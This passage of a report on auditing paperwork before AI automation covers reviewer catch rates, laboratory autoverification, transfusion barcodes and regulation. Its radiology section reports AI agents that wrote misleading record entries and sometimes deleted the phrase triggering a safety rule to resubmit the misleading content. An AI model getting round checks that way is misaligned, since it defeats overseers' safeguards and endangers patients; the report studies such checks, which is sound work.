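**The source.** A reviewer without the source can only judge whether a draft is plausible, and most of the errors in the examples above were. She can also use her memory of the visit, but it fades. The Davis doctors rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after it. A full transcript is of limited help because fifteen minutes of conversation comes to roughly 2,000 words, which takes longer to read than most doctors will spend on the whole review. Some software can link each sentence of a draft to the passage it came from, which makes false statements quick to check. But these links don't reveal omissions, so the reviewer needs another way to find them,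 such as a few words she wrote down at the end of the visit.

People in other professions can also form their own view before reading an AI draft, with little extra effort. An engineer can estimate the load on a beam before opening the AI's calculation, and a mechanic can list the parts he removed before reading the AI's entry. Each can then check the draft against something that didn't come from the software.

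**Refusal.** Reviewers have a strong reason to accept a bad draft if the only alternative is to write the document from scratch after hours. The auditor should ask when someone last threw a draft away and who did the extra work.

An auditor can measure a reviewer's catch rates by planting errors in drafts, with the precautions described earlier. Each type of error needs a separate rate, as the paediatric trial shows. The reviewer should have the same time and sources during the test as in ordinary work.

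The organisation can then compare the signed AI documents with the documents people write themselves. Reviewers have to catch at least this share of the errors in the drafts for the two to be equal:

required catch rate = 1 − (errors in human documents ÷ errors in AI drafts)

The scribe vendor reported invented content in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes. To match the doctors' rate, reviewers would have to correct about 35 per cent of the faulty AI notes (1 − 20/31). Biro's physicians corrected about 33 per cent of their faulty messages. The two studies counted different errors in different documents, so the comparison is very rough, but it shows that mediocre reviewing can be nearly good enough when the drafts are only somewhat worse than human work. If the drafts had three times as many errors as human work, reviewers would have to correct 67 per cent.

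Suppose a hospital counts 500 serious errors in every 10,000 scribe drafts and 200 in every 10,000 notes that doctors write themselves. Its reviewers need a catch rate of 60 per cent. It tests them with planted errors, first with ordinary reviewing and then with doctors who write down the main points of the visit before they open the draft. (All these figures are invented.)

| Type of error | In 10,000 drafts | Caught by ordinary review | Left | Caught when doctors note the main points first | Left |
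|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 150 | 80% | 30 | 80% | 30 |
| Wrong details | 150 | 50% | 75 | 50% | 75 |
| Omissions | 200 | 20% | 160 | 55% | 90 |
| Total | 500 | 47% | 265 | 61% | 195 |

With ordinary review, the number of serious errors in the signed notes would be 65 higher than in the doctors' own notes. If doctors first write a short list of the main points, the total falls to 195, too close to the 200 in their own notes to call an improvement. The hospital could reasonably go ahead if the scribe also leaves its doctors less exhausted, but it would have to require the list as part of the review. It should also count any errors in patients' care that doctors used to notice while writing, since a count of mistakes in the notes leaves them out.

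## Replacing the check and withdrawing the old step

The ninth step of the audit is to build a replacement for each function the paperwork performs and show that it works before withdrawing the old paperwork. If the paperwork is withdrawn as soon as the software arrives, and incident reports are relied on to reveal any harm, those reports usually come too late to help.

### Matching each function to a replacement

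Promising "human oversight" in a project plan does not replace any particular function. The table gives a specific replacement for each of the six functions of paperwork and a common way each replacement fails.

| What the old step did | Replacement | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person read the content | A comparison with data from an independent source | Software compares a dose with the patient's previous doses | Both figures come from the same document |
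| The record set off an action | A rule tied to the physical event | Borrowing the tool that opens a panel calls an inspector | The rule depends on how the AI words the entry |
| The author noticed gaps | A short judgement that the author writes before seeing the draft | A doctor notes the main problem, her plan and any doubts | The software shows her the draft first |
| Someone was answerable | A named person who answers one specific question | An engineer signs that she calculated the strength of a connection | The form asks only whether she "reviewed" it |
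| The step forced a pause | A hold point | A blood fridge stays locked until someone scans the right label | Staff routinely use the emergency override |
| Later readers could find the fault | The original, kept with the draft | The mechanic's own words stay attached to the entry | The system deletes the original after the signature |

The replacement has to act as early as the old step did. The ward clerk queried a dose before the pharmacy prepared it, so a monthly report on unusual doses would come too late to replace her check. A pause also has to leave time for a real check. *Key Messages and Progress Update* (2026), from SHOT, the UK scheme that collects reports of transfusion errors, calls the checks before a transfusion "protective pauses, not tick-box tasks".

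### How laboratories release results without a reader

Medical laboratories have been replacing human reviewers with rules for a long time. A specialist used to look over each result before it went to the doctor, and might stop one that looked impossible or did not fit the patient's earlier results. Many laboratories now let software release most results, a practice called autovalidation or autoverification.

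*National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules a laboratory should start with. The software checks for warnings from the analyser, signs of a poor sample, missing patient details, results outside set limits and suspicious changes since the last test. A result must pass every rule. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a system that sends each failed result to a specialist with the name of the rule it failed, so she knows where to start looking.

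**Range limits.** For each test, the laboratory sets a range within which the software may release a result. It can base the range on its own past results, for example by leaving out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a laboratory that calculated its ranges from six years of results and then reviewed the ranges with hormone specialists. Results that call for urgent treatment always go to a person, who tells the doctor at once.

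**Comparison with earlier results.** Comparing a patient's new result with earlier ones, which laboratories call a delta check, can reveal a normal result that belongs to somebody else. A range limit can't. Suppose a man's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 62 micromoles per litre on Monday and 98 on Wednesday. Both figures are normal for a man, but a 58 per cent rise in two days is abnormal. Either his kidneys have suddenly got worse or the second tube contains another patient's blood. The ward clerk made much the same comparison when she noticed a dose ten times the usual one.

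The laboratory has to decide how large a change is suspicious. One common limit is the reference change value:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(a² + b²)

Here a is the variation from the analyser and b is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. The √2 is included because both results vary. Rimac and colleagues give b as 4.4 per cent for creatinine. If a is 2 per cent, the limit is about 13 per cent, and a stable patient would exceed it by chance about one time in 20.

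Delta checks work best for tests in which each person's results stay within a narrow range but people differ widely from one another. The ratio of variation within a person to variation between people is 0.27 for creatinine and 0.74 for potassium. Two patients' potassium results are often so similar that swapping their tubes would hardly change the figures. Rimac and colleagues advise using the check mainly where the ratio is low. The check also needs an earlier result, so it doesn't work for new patients.

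These rules leave people a manageable number of results to read. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compared four versions of a system for a test of long-term blood sugar. The versions automatically released between 79 and 84 per cent of results. In the version that released the most, the delta check held back only about 1 per cent.

### Validation before release

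Nobody will read the results that pass the rules, so the laboratory has to test the rules first. Rimac and colleagues recommend two phases. In the first, staff enter invented results just above, just below and exactly at every limit, along with absurd values and missing data, and confirm that the software holds back the results it should. In the second, the software and a specialist judge the same real results with automatic release switched off. Staff should look most closely at the results the software would have released and the specialist would not. The laboratory also needs a way to stop automatic release at any time, and should repeat the tests whenever the rules or analysers change, and at least once a year at first.

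The second phase is a parallel run, a period in which the old step and its replacement both operate and staff compare the results. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, describe a Chinese laboratory group whose software manages the parallel run itself:

1. Staff confirm that each new rule does what its author intended. They had to delete 51 of 833 rules, most often because of a typing mistake such as a capital letter in the wrong place, which could stop the warning from appearing.
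2. The software marks each report green or red, but staff still release it. Every green report that they release unchanged adds one to a counter.
3. When the counter reaches a target, such as 3,000, the software may start releasing reports of that kind.
4. If staff change a green report because a rule was wrong or missing, the counter returns to zero and automatic release stops.

This comparison revealed gaps in the rules for six of 30 tests. Cortisol, for example, rises and falls during the day, but no rule accounted for when staff had taken the sample.

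The last rule is worth copying because it restores the old step without waiting for a meeting. The counter is less convincing. Staff see the green mark before they decide, so they could fill the counter by clicking through 3,000 green reports without reading them. Hiding the mark until they decide would make this a much better test. Even 3,000 genuine agreements in a row can't rule out one wrong release in every 1,000 reports. A Chinese standard cited in the study sets a higher minimum of three months, 50,000 reports or both.

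The group had released more than 3.5 million reports automatically without a complaint from a doctor. This is only mildly reassuring, because a doctor who receives a wrong but plausible result has no reason to complain.

Laboratory results are also unusually easy to check because they are numbers and the patient's earlier result often provides an independent comparison. An organisation that wants to automate a form should first look for similar data. Dosages, dates and part numbers often have an earlier value to compare with, but a doctor's impression of a patient usually does not.

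### Barcodes for blood transfusion

A transfusion of the wrong blood group can kill. Staff taking the sample that determines the group may put one patient's blood in a tube with another's name on it, or a nurse may later connect a bag of blood to the wrong patient. Hospitals traditionally have two people compare the patient, the wristband and the label. The *2024 bedside transfusion audit report* from NHSBT, England's blood service, found that two people checking independently were more likely to cover every step between them, but that in 7.0 per cent of checks nobody asked the patient to state their name and date of birth.

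With a barcode system, a nurse scans the wristband and the bag, and the software confirms that they match. For samples, the system prints the label at the bedside after she scans the wristband. Murphy, Addison and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic identification systems reduce the number of wrong components transfused*, compared the two methods at 93 UK hospitals over two years. The table shows near misses, which are errors that staff discovered before the transfusion.

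| Step where the error occurred | Manual | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Taking and labelling the sample | 1 in 3,474 units | 1 in 22,137 units |
| Collecting blood from the fridge | About 1 in 40,000 | None in 732,012 |
| Giving the blood at the bedside | 1 in 767,854 | 1 in 20,533 |

Barcodes greatly reduced errors in sampling and collection. At the bedside, recorded near misses were 37 times as common with scanners, largely because the scanners revealed them. In 13 of the 20 near misses, staff had gone to the wrong patient and the scanner warned them.

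Better detection may not explain the whole difference. If staff without scanners had made such errors at the same rate, there would have been about 75 in their 1.5 million units. The hospitals knew of four (two near misses and two wrong transfusions). Staff without scanners may have corrected themselves and reported nothing, or staff with scanners may have stopped asking patients their names, a kind of overreliance that Murphy and colleagues warn about. A hospital can find out which explanation is right by watching whether nurses still ask.

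*Implementation and Effectiveness of a Bar Code–Based Transfusion Management System* (Chou, Chen and colleagues, 2019) covers the first seven years of a barcode system at a 3,000-bed hospital in Taipei. Incidents of wrong labelling or wrong blood in the tube fell from an average of 14 a year in 2008–2010 to two in 2016 and one in 2017. Most of the improvement came from fewer incomplete labels and fewer forms that did not match their tubes. The most dangerous kind of incident, a correctly labelled tube containing another patient's blood, fell much less clearly. There were four in the three years before barcodes and nine in the seven years after, about 1.3 a year in both periods, although the number of orders grew.

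Staff also found ways around the scanner. In 2015, they caused two near misses by scanning a barcode on the patient's chart instead of the wristband. The hospital then added the time of printing to the wristband's code and made the software accept only the latest code. In 2016, a patient received the wrong blood during an operation because sterile drapes covered the wristband and nobody scanned it. The system's designers had assumed that staff could always reach the patient's wrist.

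Dunbar and Kaufman (2022), in *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors*, collected 331 such errors from 11 countries, all caught before a transfusion. In 43 of them, staff had misused an electronic identification system or not used one that was available. A second blood sample, taken separately to confirm the blood group, caught 38 of the 331. American and British guidelines let hospitals drop this second sample once they have electronic identification, but Dunbar and Kaufman suggest that hospitals consider keeping it. That seems sensible, since the second sample can reveal errors made when someone bypasses the scanner.

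### When to drop a duplicate form

After introducing barcodes, the Taipei hospital kept a printed request form, which nurses wrapped around each labelled tube so that the blood bank could check the label against it. Incidents rose in late 2012 and early 2013, and four of the 13 involved the wrong form around a tube. New blood samples showed that all four tubes had the right label. The form was now causing mistakes, and the hospital stopped using it in June 2013.

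In Dunbar and Kaufman's collection, however, 71 of the 331 errors were found because the paperwork, sample and label did not agree. A duplicate form can therefore be a valuable check at one hospital and a nuisance at another. Taipei settled the question well by testing the blood whenever paper and label disagreed, to see which was wrong. But there were only four cases, and once the form was gone, nobody could count the errors it might have revealed.

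### Safeguards for AI agents in radiology

AI agents can look up documents and write entries in a patient's record themselves. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (November 2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested whether automatic checks before each entry could keep false information out. Six AI models carried out tasks such as recording whether a doctor knew about an urgent finding and preparing notes for a meeting on cancer treatment. The patients were invented, and in 43 of the 91 cases one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. One letter, for example, put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

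| Safeguards before each entry | Cases with a severe error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and an AI checker | 13.2% |

The small improvement from the rules alone could be chance. The rules and the checker together cut severe errors by 6.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. But 17.4 per cent of the cases with misleading information still ended in a severe error.

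The agents usually had the misleading document open whether or not they went on to make a severe error, and 58 per cent of their seriously wrong statements in these cases cited it. A rule can confirm that a letter exists, is current and concerns the right patient, but the letter may still name the wrong lung. The AI checker read the same documents as the agent, so it could easily make the same mistake. The researchers tried replacing it with a much larger model for two of the agents, and this did not reduce errors. A more independent check would involve going back to the scan or asking the doctor who examined the patient.

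About two-thirds of the blocked entries were correct. The agents revised them, but on a ward each unnecessary block could interrupt a person, who may learn to override later ones. A severe error still remained in 41 of the 170 cases with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the phrase that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the misleading part.

Every severe error occurred when the agent wrote its entry or declared the task complete. Eminovic and colleagues therefore suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm before an agent closes a task. This confirmation is a hold point, and it protects the patient only if the person looks at the conflict. The error rates come from cases built to be difficult, so a hospital should not expect the same rates in daily use.

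### Checking for what is missing

An automated checker needs separate help to catch omissions, because telling it to look for missing information is not enough. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checkers received that instruction and answered yes or no. They flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones.

Changing the task worked better. The AI first listed the important facts from the consultation, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. A second pass removed weak or duplicate facts. The checker then marked each remaining fact as present in the note or absent from it. This method flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 per cent of the complete ones, and it named the missing fact, so a doctor could deal with the warning in seconds. The improved prompt described earlier did all of this more cheaply,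 in a single request, and flagged more notes of both kinds.

If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the longer method would correctly flag about 37 of them and raise 23 false alarms. A doctor who read only the flagged notes would miss the other 113 with omissions. The method is therefore useful alongside human review but doesn't justify stopping it. It also tended not to flag a fact's removal from its proper place if the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The cut-offs that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial AI scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

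A form can make the task much easier because the organisation already knows what should be on it. The software can check separately for the allergy, the stop date and each of the patient's regular drugs, and compare the results with the pharmacy's records.

### Withdrawing the old step in stages

During the parallel run, the old step still determines what happens to the patient or the aircraft. The people doing it should not see the software's answer until they have given their own. Someone then checks every disagreement against a written definition of an error. The same definition has to apply to both the old step and the software, because a stricter or looser one can change the error count severalfold, as it did in the audit of AI scribes' notes. The run should last long enough to include nights, weekends and some unusual cases.

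The organisation should make the change in a few units first. The Taipei hospital tried its system on two wards for three months and then introduced it in regular wards and intensive care. Operating rooms followed in 2015 and the emergency department in 2016. Stopping the old step in some units while others keep it also provides a comparison group, which most of the before-and-after studies in this field lacked. If possible, the organisation should choose the first units at random, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts.

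**Indicators.** No single figure shows whether the replacement works.

| Indicator | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections by later readers | More errors are reaching them | Fewer errors, or readers who trust the software too much |
| Near misses | More errors, or a check that reveals more of them | Fewer errors, or less reporting |
| Share of documents the new check rejects | More errors, or rules that are too strict | Fewer errors, or staff who have found a way round it |
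| Errors in a random sample of finished documents | More residual errors | Fewer residual errors |

The random sample takes the most work, but it is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on somebody noticing an error during ordinary work.

Serious harm is too rare for incident counts to provide an early warning. According to *Enhancing blood transfusion safety through RFID-based verification and human factors engineering*, Italy recorded 11 transfusions of the wrong blood in 2023, when its hospitals gave more than 2.8 million units. At that rate, a hospital that gives 20,000 units a year would see one about every 13 years. If a bad change doubled the risk, the hospital would see one about every six years, and the managers who approved the change might have left by then.

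National figures have the same problem. *Headline Data* (Narayan, Hughes and Poles, 2026) counted 4,046 reports to the UK scheme in 2025. The *SHOT Report* (2026), a summary by AABB, an international association for transfusion medicine, adds that about a third were near misses and only eight were transfusions of an incompatible blood group. Because near misses are far more common, they give a much earlier signal, but they depend on people reporting them. Removing a step can reduce the number of reports because the person who used to notice the errors no longer sees the document.

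**A threshold for restoring the step.** Managers should agree beforehand how many corrections would make them restore the old step, because once they have paid for software they will find reasons to explain away a bad month. Suppose clerks catch some wrong doses while copying orders, and pharmacists normally correct another 12 per 1,000 orders. Two wards that stop copying will send the pharmacists about 6,000 orders in 12 weeks. The pharmacists would make about 72 corrections if nothing changed, and about 94 if the clerks' catches disappeared and nothing replaced them. A threshold of more than 86 corrections would raise a false alarm about one time in 20 and detect that loss about three times in four. With only 1,000 orders, the expected figures would be 12 and 16, which are too close to tell apart.

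A threshold based on pharmacists' corrections works only while pharmacists keep reading carefully, so if corrections fall sharply, someone should also check a random sample. A single error of the most serious kind should suspend the change until someone has explained the error.

An organisation can restore a step only if somebody remembers how to do it. In Taipei, the paper procedure stayed in force for computer failures and emergencies. In *A framework checklist for implementing bedside electronic transfusion systems*, McCullagh, Makki and colleagues (2025) also advise hospitals to keep training staff in manual checks, even though the new systems need one person at the bedside instead of two. They also recommend an easy way to report faulty devices, since staff with a broken scanner will invent a workaround. Manual practice has to include the knowledge that made the old check useful, because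 a clerk who has copied no orders for a year can still fill in the form but may no longer know what a normal dose looks like.

### A completed audit record

The record below covers the ward clerk's form from the opening example. All the figures are invented, and the counts from the map and the follow-up sample match those given earlier.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Form and proposed change | Medication order form for the pharmacy. Software would read the doctor's handwriting and fill in the form, which the ward clerk does now. |
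| Stated purpose | To give the pharmacy a legible order. |
| Who catches errors? | The clerk caught six wrong doses in 1,000 orders over four weeks by comparing them with the ward's usual doses. |
| What does the form set in motion? | The pharmacy prepares the drug. The clerk also phones the pharmacy about urgent orders, which no procedure mentions. |
| What does the signature mean? | The clerk's initials mean only that she copied the order. |
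| What does the author notice? | No change, since doctors will still write the orders themselves. |
| Is the check working or empty? | Working. Doctors confirmed two of the six catches, and the original orders support the other four. |
| Catch rate | About 23 per cent of wrong doses (95 per cent interval 12 to 48). |
| Errors added | About eight in 1,000 orders by the clerk, mostly wrong times, and four by the software. |
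| Cost of removal without a replacement | Two more errors in every 1,000 orders would reach the pharmacist (6 + 4 − 8). Four of the clerk's six catches were within the limits in the pharmacist's reference, so she would probably have missed them. |
| Is a person's review enough? | No. The pharmacist doesn't know each ward's usual doses. |
| Replacement | The software holds any dose outside the ward's usual range or far from the patient's last dose until a pharmacist has called the doctor. It alerts the pharmacy to urgent orders and attaches an image of the handwriting. |
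| Parallel run | Eight weeks and 2,000 orders. The clerk caught 11 errors. The software caught 29, including ten of hers, and raised 41 false alarms. It missed an order for a patient who had gone home, so the hospital added a comparison with the ward's bed list. |
| First withdrawal | Two of eight similar wards, drawn at random, for 12 weeks. The other six keep copying. |
| Restore copying if | Pharmacists correct more than 86 wrong doses in 6,000 orders, or one dose at least ten times the ward's usual amount reaches a patient. |
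| Skills kept | Clerks on the two wards copy all orders by hand one day a month. Paper forms stay in the cupboard. |
| Decision | Go ahead on two wards once the hospital has confirmed its legal duties to assess the change. The chief pharmacist decides about the other six after 12 weeks and can restore copying at any time. |

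## What the rules require before paperwork is automated

The last step of the audit is to find out whether anyone has to approve the change, and whether their review would cover a hidden safety function. Hospitals, chemical plants and airlines usually make the decision themselves, and a regulator may see their reasoning only after something has gone wrong.

Laws on software mostly classify a product by the purpose its maker states. That stated purpose never includes a hidden safety function, so these laws tend not to cover the loss of that function when the paperwork is automated. Rules on managing change are more likely to cover it, because they start from what will be different at the workplace.

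### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex III does not list pharmacy order forms or aircraft task cards.

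The Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the rules on classification, gives four conditions, and a system has to meet only one:

- The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, intends it to perform "a narrow procedural task".
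- The provider intends it to improve the result of something a person has already done.
- The provider intends it to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and not to replace or influence a person's finished assessment without proper human review.
- The provider intends it to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" for one of the listed uses.

The Act exempts preparatory work because such work can have very little effect on the assessment that follows, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Examples include indexing files, translating documents, and processing text and speech. Freshfields, another law firm, gives turning unstructured information into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The exemption is sensible for simple tools, since few people would want a file-search tool to face the same requirements as software that decides which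 patient a doctor sees first.

The exemption could cover a system that removes a safety check, as a hypothetical emergency department shows. A receptionist types each arriving patient's complaint into the triage system. A few times a month, she fetches the nurse at once because someone who said "indigestion" is grey and sweating. The hospital replaces her with a kiosk that turns the patient's spoken words into the same entry. The maker can argue that the kiosk performs a narrow procedural task, and that is a good argument if it transcribes accurately. The nurse still receives the word "indigestion", but nobody fetches her when the patient looks seriously ill.

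A listed system that profiles people, for example by using their data to predict their health or performance at work, is always high-risk and cannot be exempted. The provider of an exempt system must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the assessment. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form.

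The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the high-risk classification if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) adds that, under the guidelines, having a person involved does not change a system's classification, though it may help to show that the system's task is only preparatory. A promise that somebody will review the output is therefore not enough to qualify for the exemption.

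In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of a safety component for regulated products. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. That exception could cover a component that misreads doses, but it would not cover the loss of the ward clerk's check, because the software that replaced her did not malfunction.

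The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The same regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

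Even then, the provider classifies the system and does much of the compliance work. A software company can test how well its product reads handwriting, but only a hospital can find out what its own clerk used to notice.

### Administrative software in American device law

American law has a similar exclusion. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to clear them before a hospital uses them. One is software intended for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules, stock control and laboratory workflow. Another is an electronic record equivalent to a paper chart, provided that, among other conditions, its maker doesn't intend it to interpret or analyse the record for diagnosis or treatment.

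The reason is again proportion, since device regulation exists for products that can injure patients, and a billing program seldom does. But people doing administrative work also talk to patients. Suppose a clerk who phones people to book MRI scans sometimes learns that a patient has a pacemaker that the doctor left off the request. If online booking replaces the calls, the radiographer's questions on the day become the only remaining check. The booking software would normally still fall under the exclusion, even if the clerk had found many pacemakers this way.

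"Not high-risk" and "not a medical device" are legal classifications of the software, and assigning them did not require anyone to study the old task. A hospital should not treat either one as evidence that the old task protected nobody.

### AI scribes in England

England's health service is adopting AI scribes quickly while regulators are still working out the rules. In January 2026, NHS England urged health providers to adopt the scribes and published a register of the first 19 suppliers. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) notes that these suppliers had self-certified as meeting the core requirements.

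By the end of August, 27 AI scribes were in use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the medicines regulator, the MHRA, had not classified scribes as medical devices, so they did not have to undergo its tests of safety and effectiveness. NHS England had taken a stricter view in its 2025 guidance, where it expected that a scribe that summarises a consultation would probably count as a device. The MHRA issued its own guidance in August, and a national commission was due to send it recommendations on AI at about the same time. A hospital should therefore check a product's current status with the MHRA and not rely on the supplier's description.

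Errors in patients' records prompted the patient watchdog Healthwatch England to investigate. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on a YouGov survey of 4,039 adults in April and accounts sent in by 44 people. Several patients had found errors that a professional had missed. One, who worked in health care herself, spotted a wrong diagnosis in her summary. In a case Stanciuc describes, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but the AI scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told the damage was there.

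These accounts show that errors get past the clinician's review, but not how often. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to write in, and one person found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. In the poll, 69 per cent said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its output. Healthwatch England wants regulators to spell out clinicians' duty to check summaries and how to do it.

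The audit should include patients who read their own notes among the people who can catch errors. They know what they said, but many never open the note, and few can tell whether a drug name is wrong. The doctor is more likely to catch an error if the software keeps the source of the note, such as a transcript. In BJGP Life's *The double-edged sword*, a general practitioner describes an AI scribe's note that said he had told a patient to continue taking Prozac. Nobody had mentioned the drug, and it was not in the scribe's transcript, so comparing the note with the transcript would have exposed the error.

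An AI scribe can also change what patients say. Only 23 per cent of people in the poll said they would be comfortable with one while discussing domestic abuse, compared with 48 per cent at a routine health check. If a patient withholds something because software is listening, the note can still match the conversation, so a reviewer comparing the two will not find anything missing.

In England, the rule most likely to cover a lost check is DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for digital health systems, whether or not they are medical devices. A health organisation that introduces such a system must have a suitably experienced clinician oversee the assessment of its risks. It must keep a hazard log of the ways the system could contribute to harm and what the organisation is doing about each. It must also write a safety case that sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough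 to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, puts similar duties on the supplier.

A team that starts from possible software faults could complete all of this without considering the problems staff used to catch. But the log can also record lost checks, and the auditor can add them. The table compares an ordinary entry for a scribe with one for a lost check.

| | Software fault | Lost check |
|---|---|---|
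| Hazard | The note names the wrong drug | The doctor no longer notices, while typing, that she forgot a question |
| What the software did wrong | Misheard the name | Nothing |
| Control | The doctor compares drug names with the prescription | The doctor writes down the main points and her doubts before opening the draft |
| Evidence | Errors left in a sample of signed notes | Changes of plan after writing a note, compared with changes after reviewing a draft |

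### Management of change in chemical plants

American chemical plants have to review a change before they make it, whatever the purpose of any software involved. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator, covers processes that involve more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances. The employer needs a written procedure for managing changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of such a process, and changes to facilities that affect it. Before each change, someone must consider:

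- the technical basis for it
- its impact on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also train affected workers before the changed process starts. The employer authorises each change without advance approval from OSHA. A parallel environmental rule, which J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces, lists the same five considerations.

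Suppose an operator walks round a plant every two hours, writes down the pressure in each tank, and sometimes smells a leak on the way. Replacing the written log with automatic readings changes both equipment and a procedure, so the rule should apply. The reviewers must consider the effect on safety, and someone who has done the round would probably mention that operators sometimes smell leaks.

Changing who does the work can also require a review. In *Management of Organizational Change*, a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, Fairfax (2009) wrote that the changes needing review include cuts in staffing, changes in staff experience and contracting out, if they affect a covered process. He excluded changes to corporate or administrative staff whose duties don't relate to operations or maintenance. A clerk who types up pipe inspections is a borderline case, and a manager who goes by her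 job title could skip the review. She works in an office, but if she notices that a pipe wall is much thinner than last year, her work plainly relates to maintenance.

The rule also exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". That definition fits equipment such as a valve better than it fits a clerk's job. If the only specification for her job is to copy the inspector's figures into a database, a manager might argue that accurate software satisfies it. If that argument were accepted, her comparison with last year's figures would be lost without a review, because it was never in the specification.

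The memorandum is also a weak basis for a requirement. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, had wanted OSHA to amend the rule itself. The Board considered a memorandum much less permanent and doubted that one gave employers fair warning of what they had to do. A plant can avoid the uncertainty by adding one question to its own change form: "What did the person who used to write this record notice, or set in motion?" A hospital or engineering firm with no such legal duty could use the same form.

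### Safety risk management in aviation

American airlines must run a safety management system under Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations. Before an airline introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops an operating procedure, it must analyse the system, identify hazards and assess the risks. The analysis must consider the system's function and purpose, its processes, and the people and equipment it needs. If the risk is unacceptable, the airline must design controls and, before putting them in place, judge whether they will make the risk acceptable.

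An airline that has AI draft its maintenance entries is revising a system, so the duty should apply even if the finished entries look the same. Because the analysis covers people as well as equipment, analysts have a reason to ask what a mechanic does while writing an entry. They may still miss those steps if they work only from the manual. At Continental Express, the manual did not accurately describe how shifts handed over work. Separate rules on required inspection items still require a second person, even when AI drafts the entry.

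The airline's managers accept the remaining risk, under the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight. Part 5 also covers charter operators and some manufacturers, but not independent repair shops. An airline must include those shops in its analysis if they will use the new tool. The European Union's Part-145 does require repair organisations to identify hazards and manage the risks. The AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law, although officials writing aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account.

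The table summarises when each rule requires a review and whether the reviewers would have to consider a lost check.

| Sector | Rule | What triggers a review | Must it consider lost checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses and regulated products, EU | AI Act | The system's intended purpose makes it high-risk (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Not expressly; an exempt system needs only the provider's documented assessment and registration |
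| Health care, US | Medical device law | The software's intended use makes it a device | No, if the software is purely administrative |
| Health care, England | DCB0160 | A health organisation introduces or significantly changes a digital system | Yes, if the team recognises the loss as a hazard |
| Chemical processing, US | Management of change | A change to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, except a replacement in kind | Yes, as part of the impact on safety, but a change to administrative staff may not trigger a review |
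| Airlines, US | Safety risk management | A new or revised system, or a new operating procedure | Yes, if the analysis identifies the loss as a hazard |
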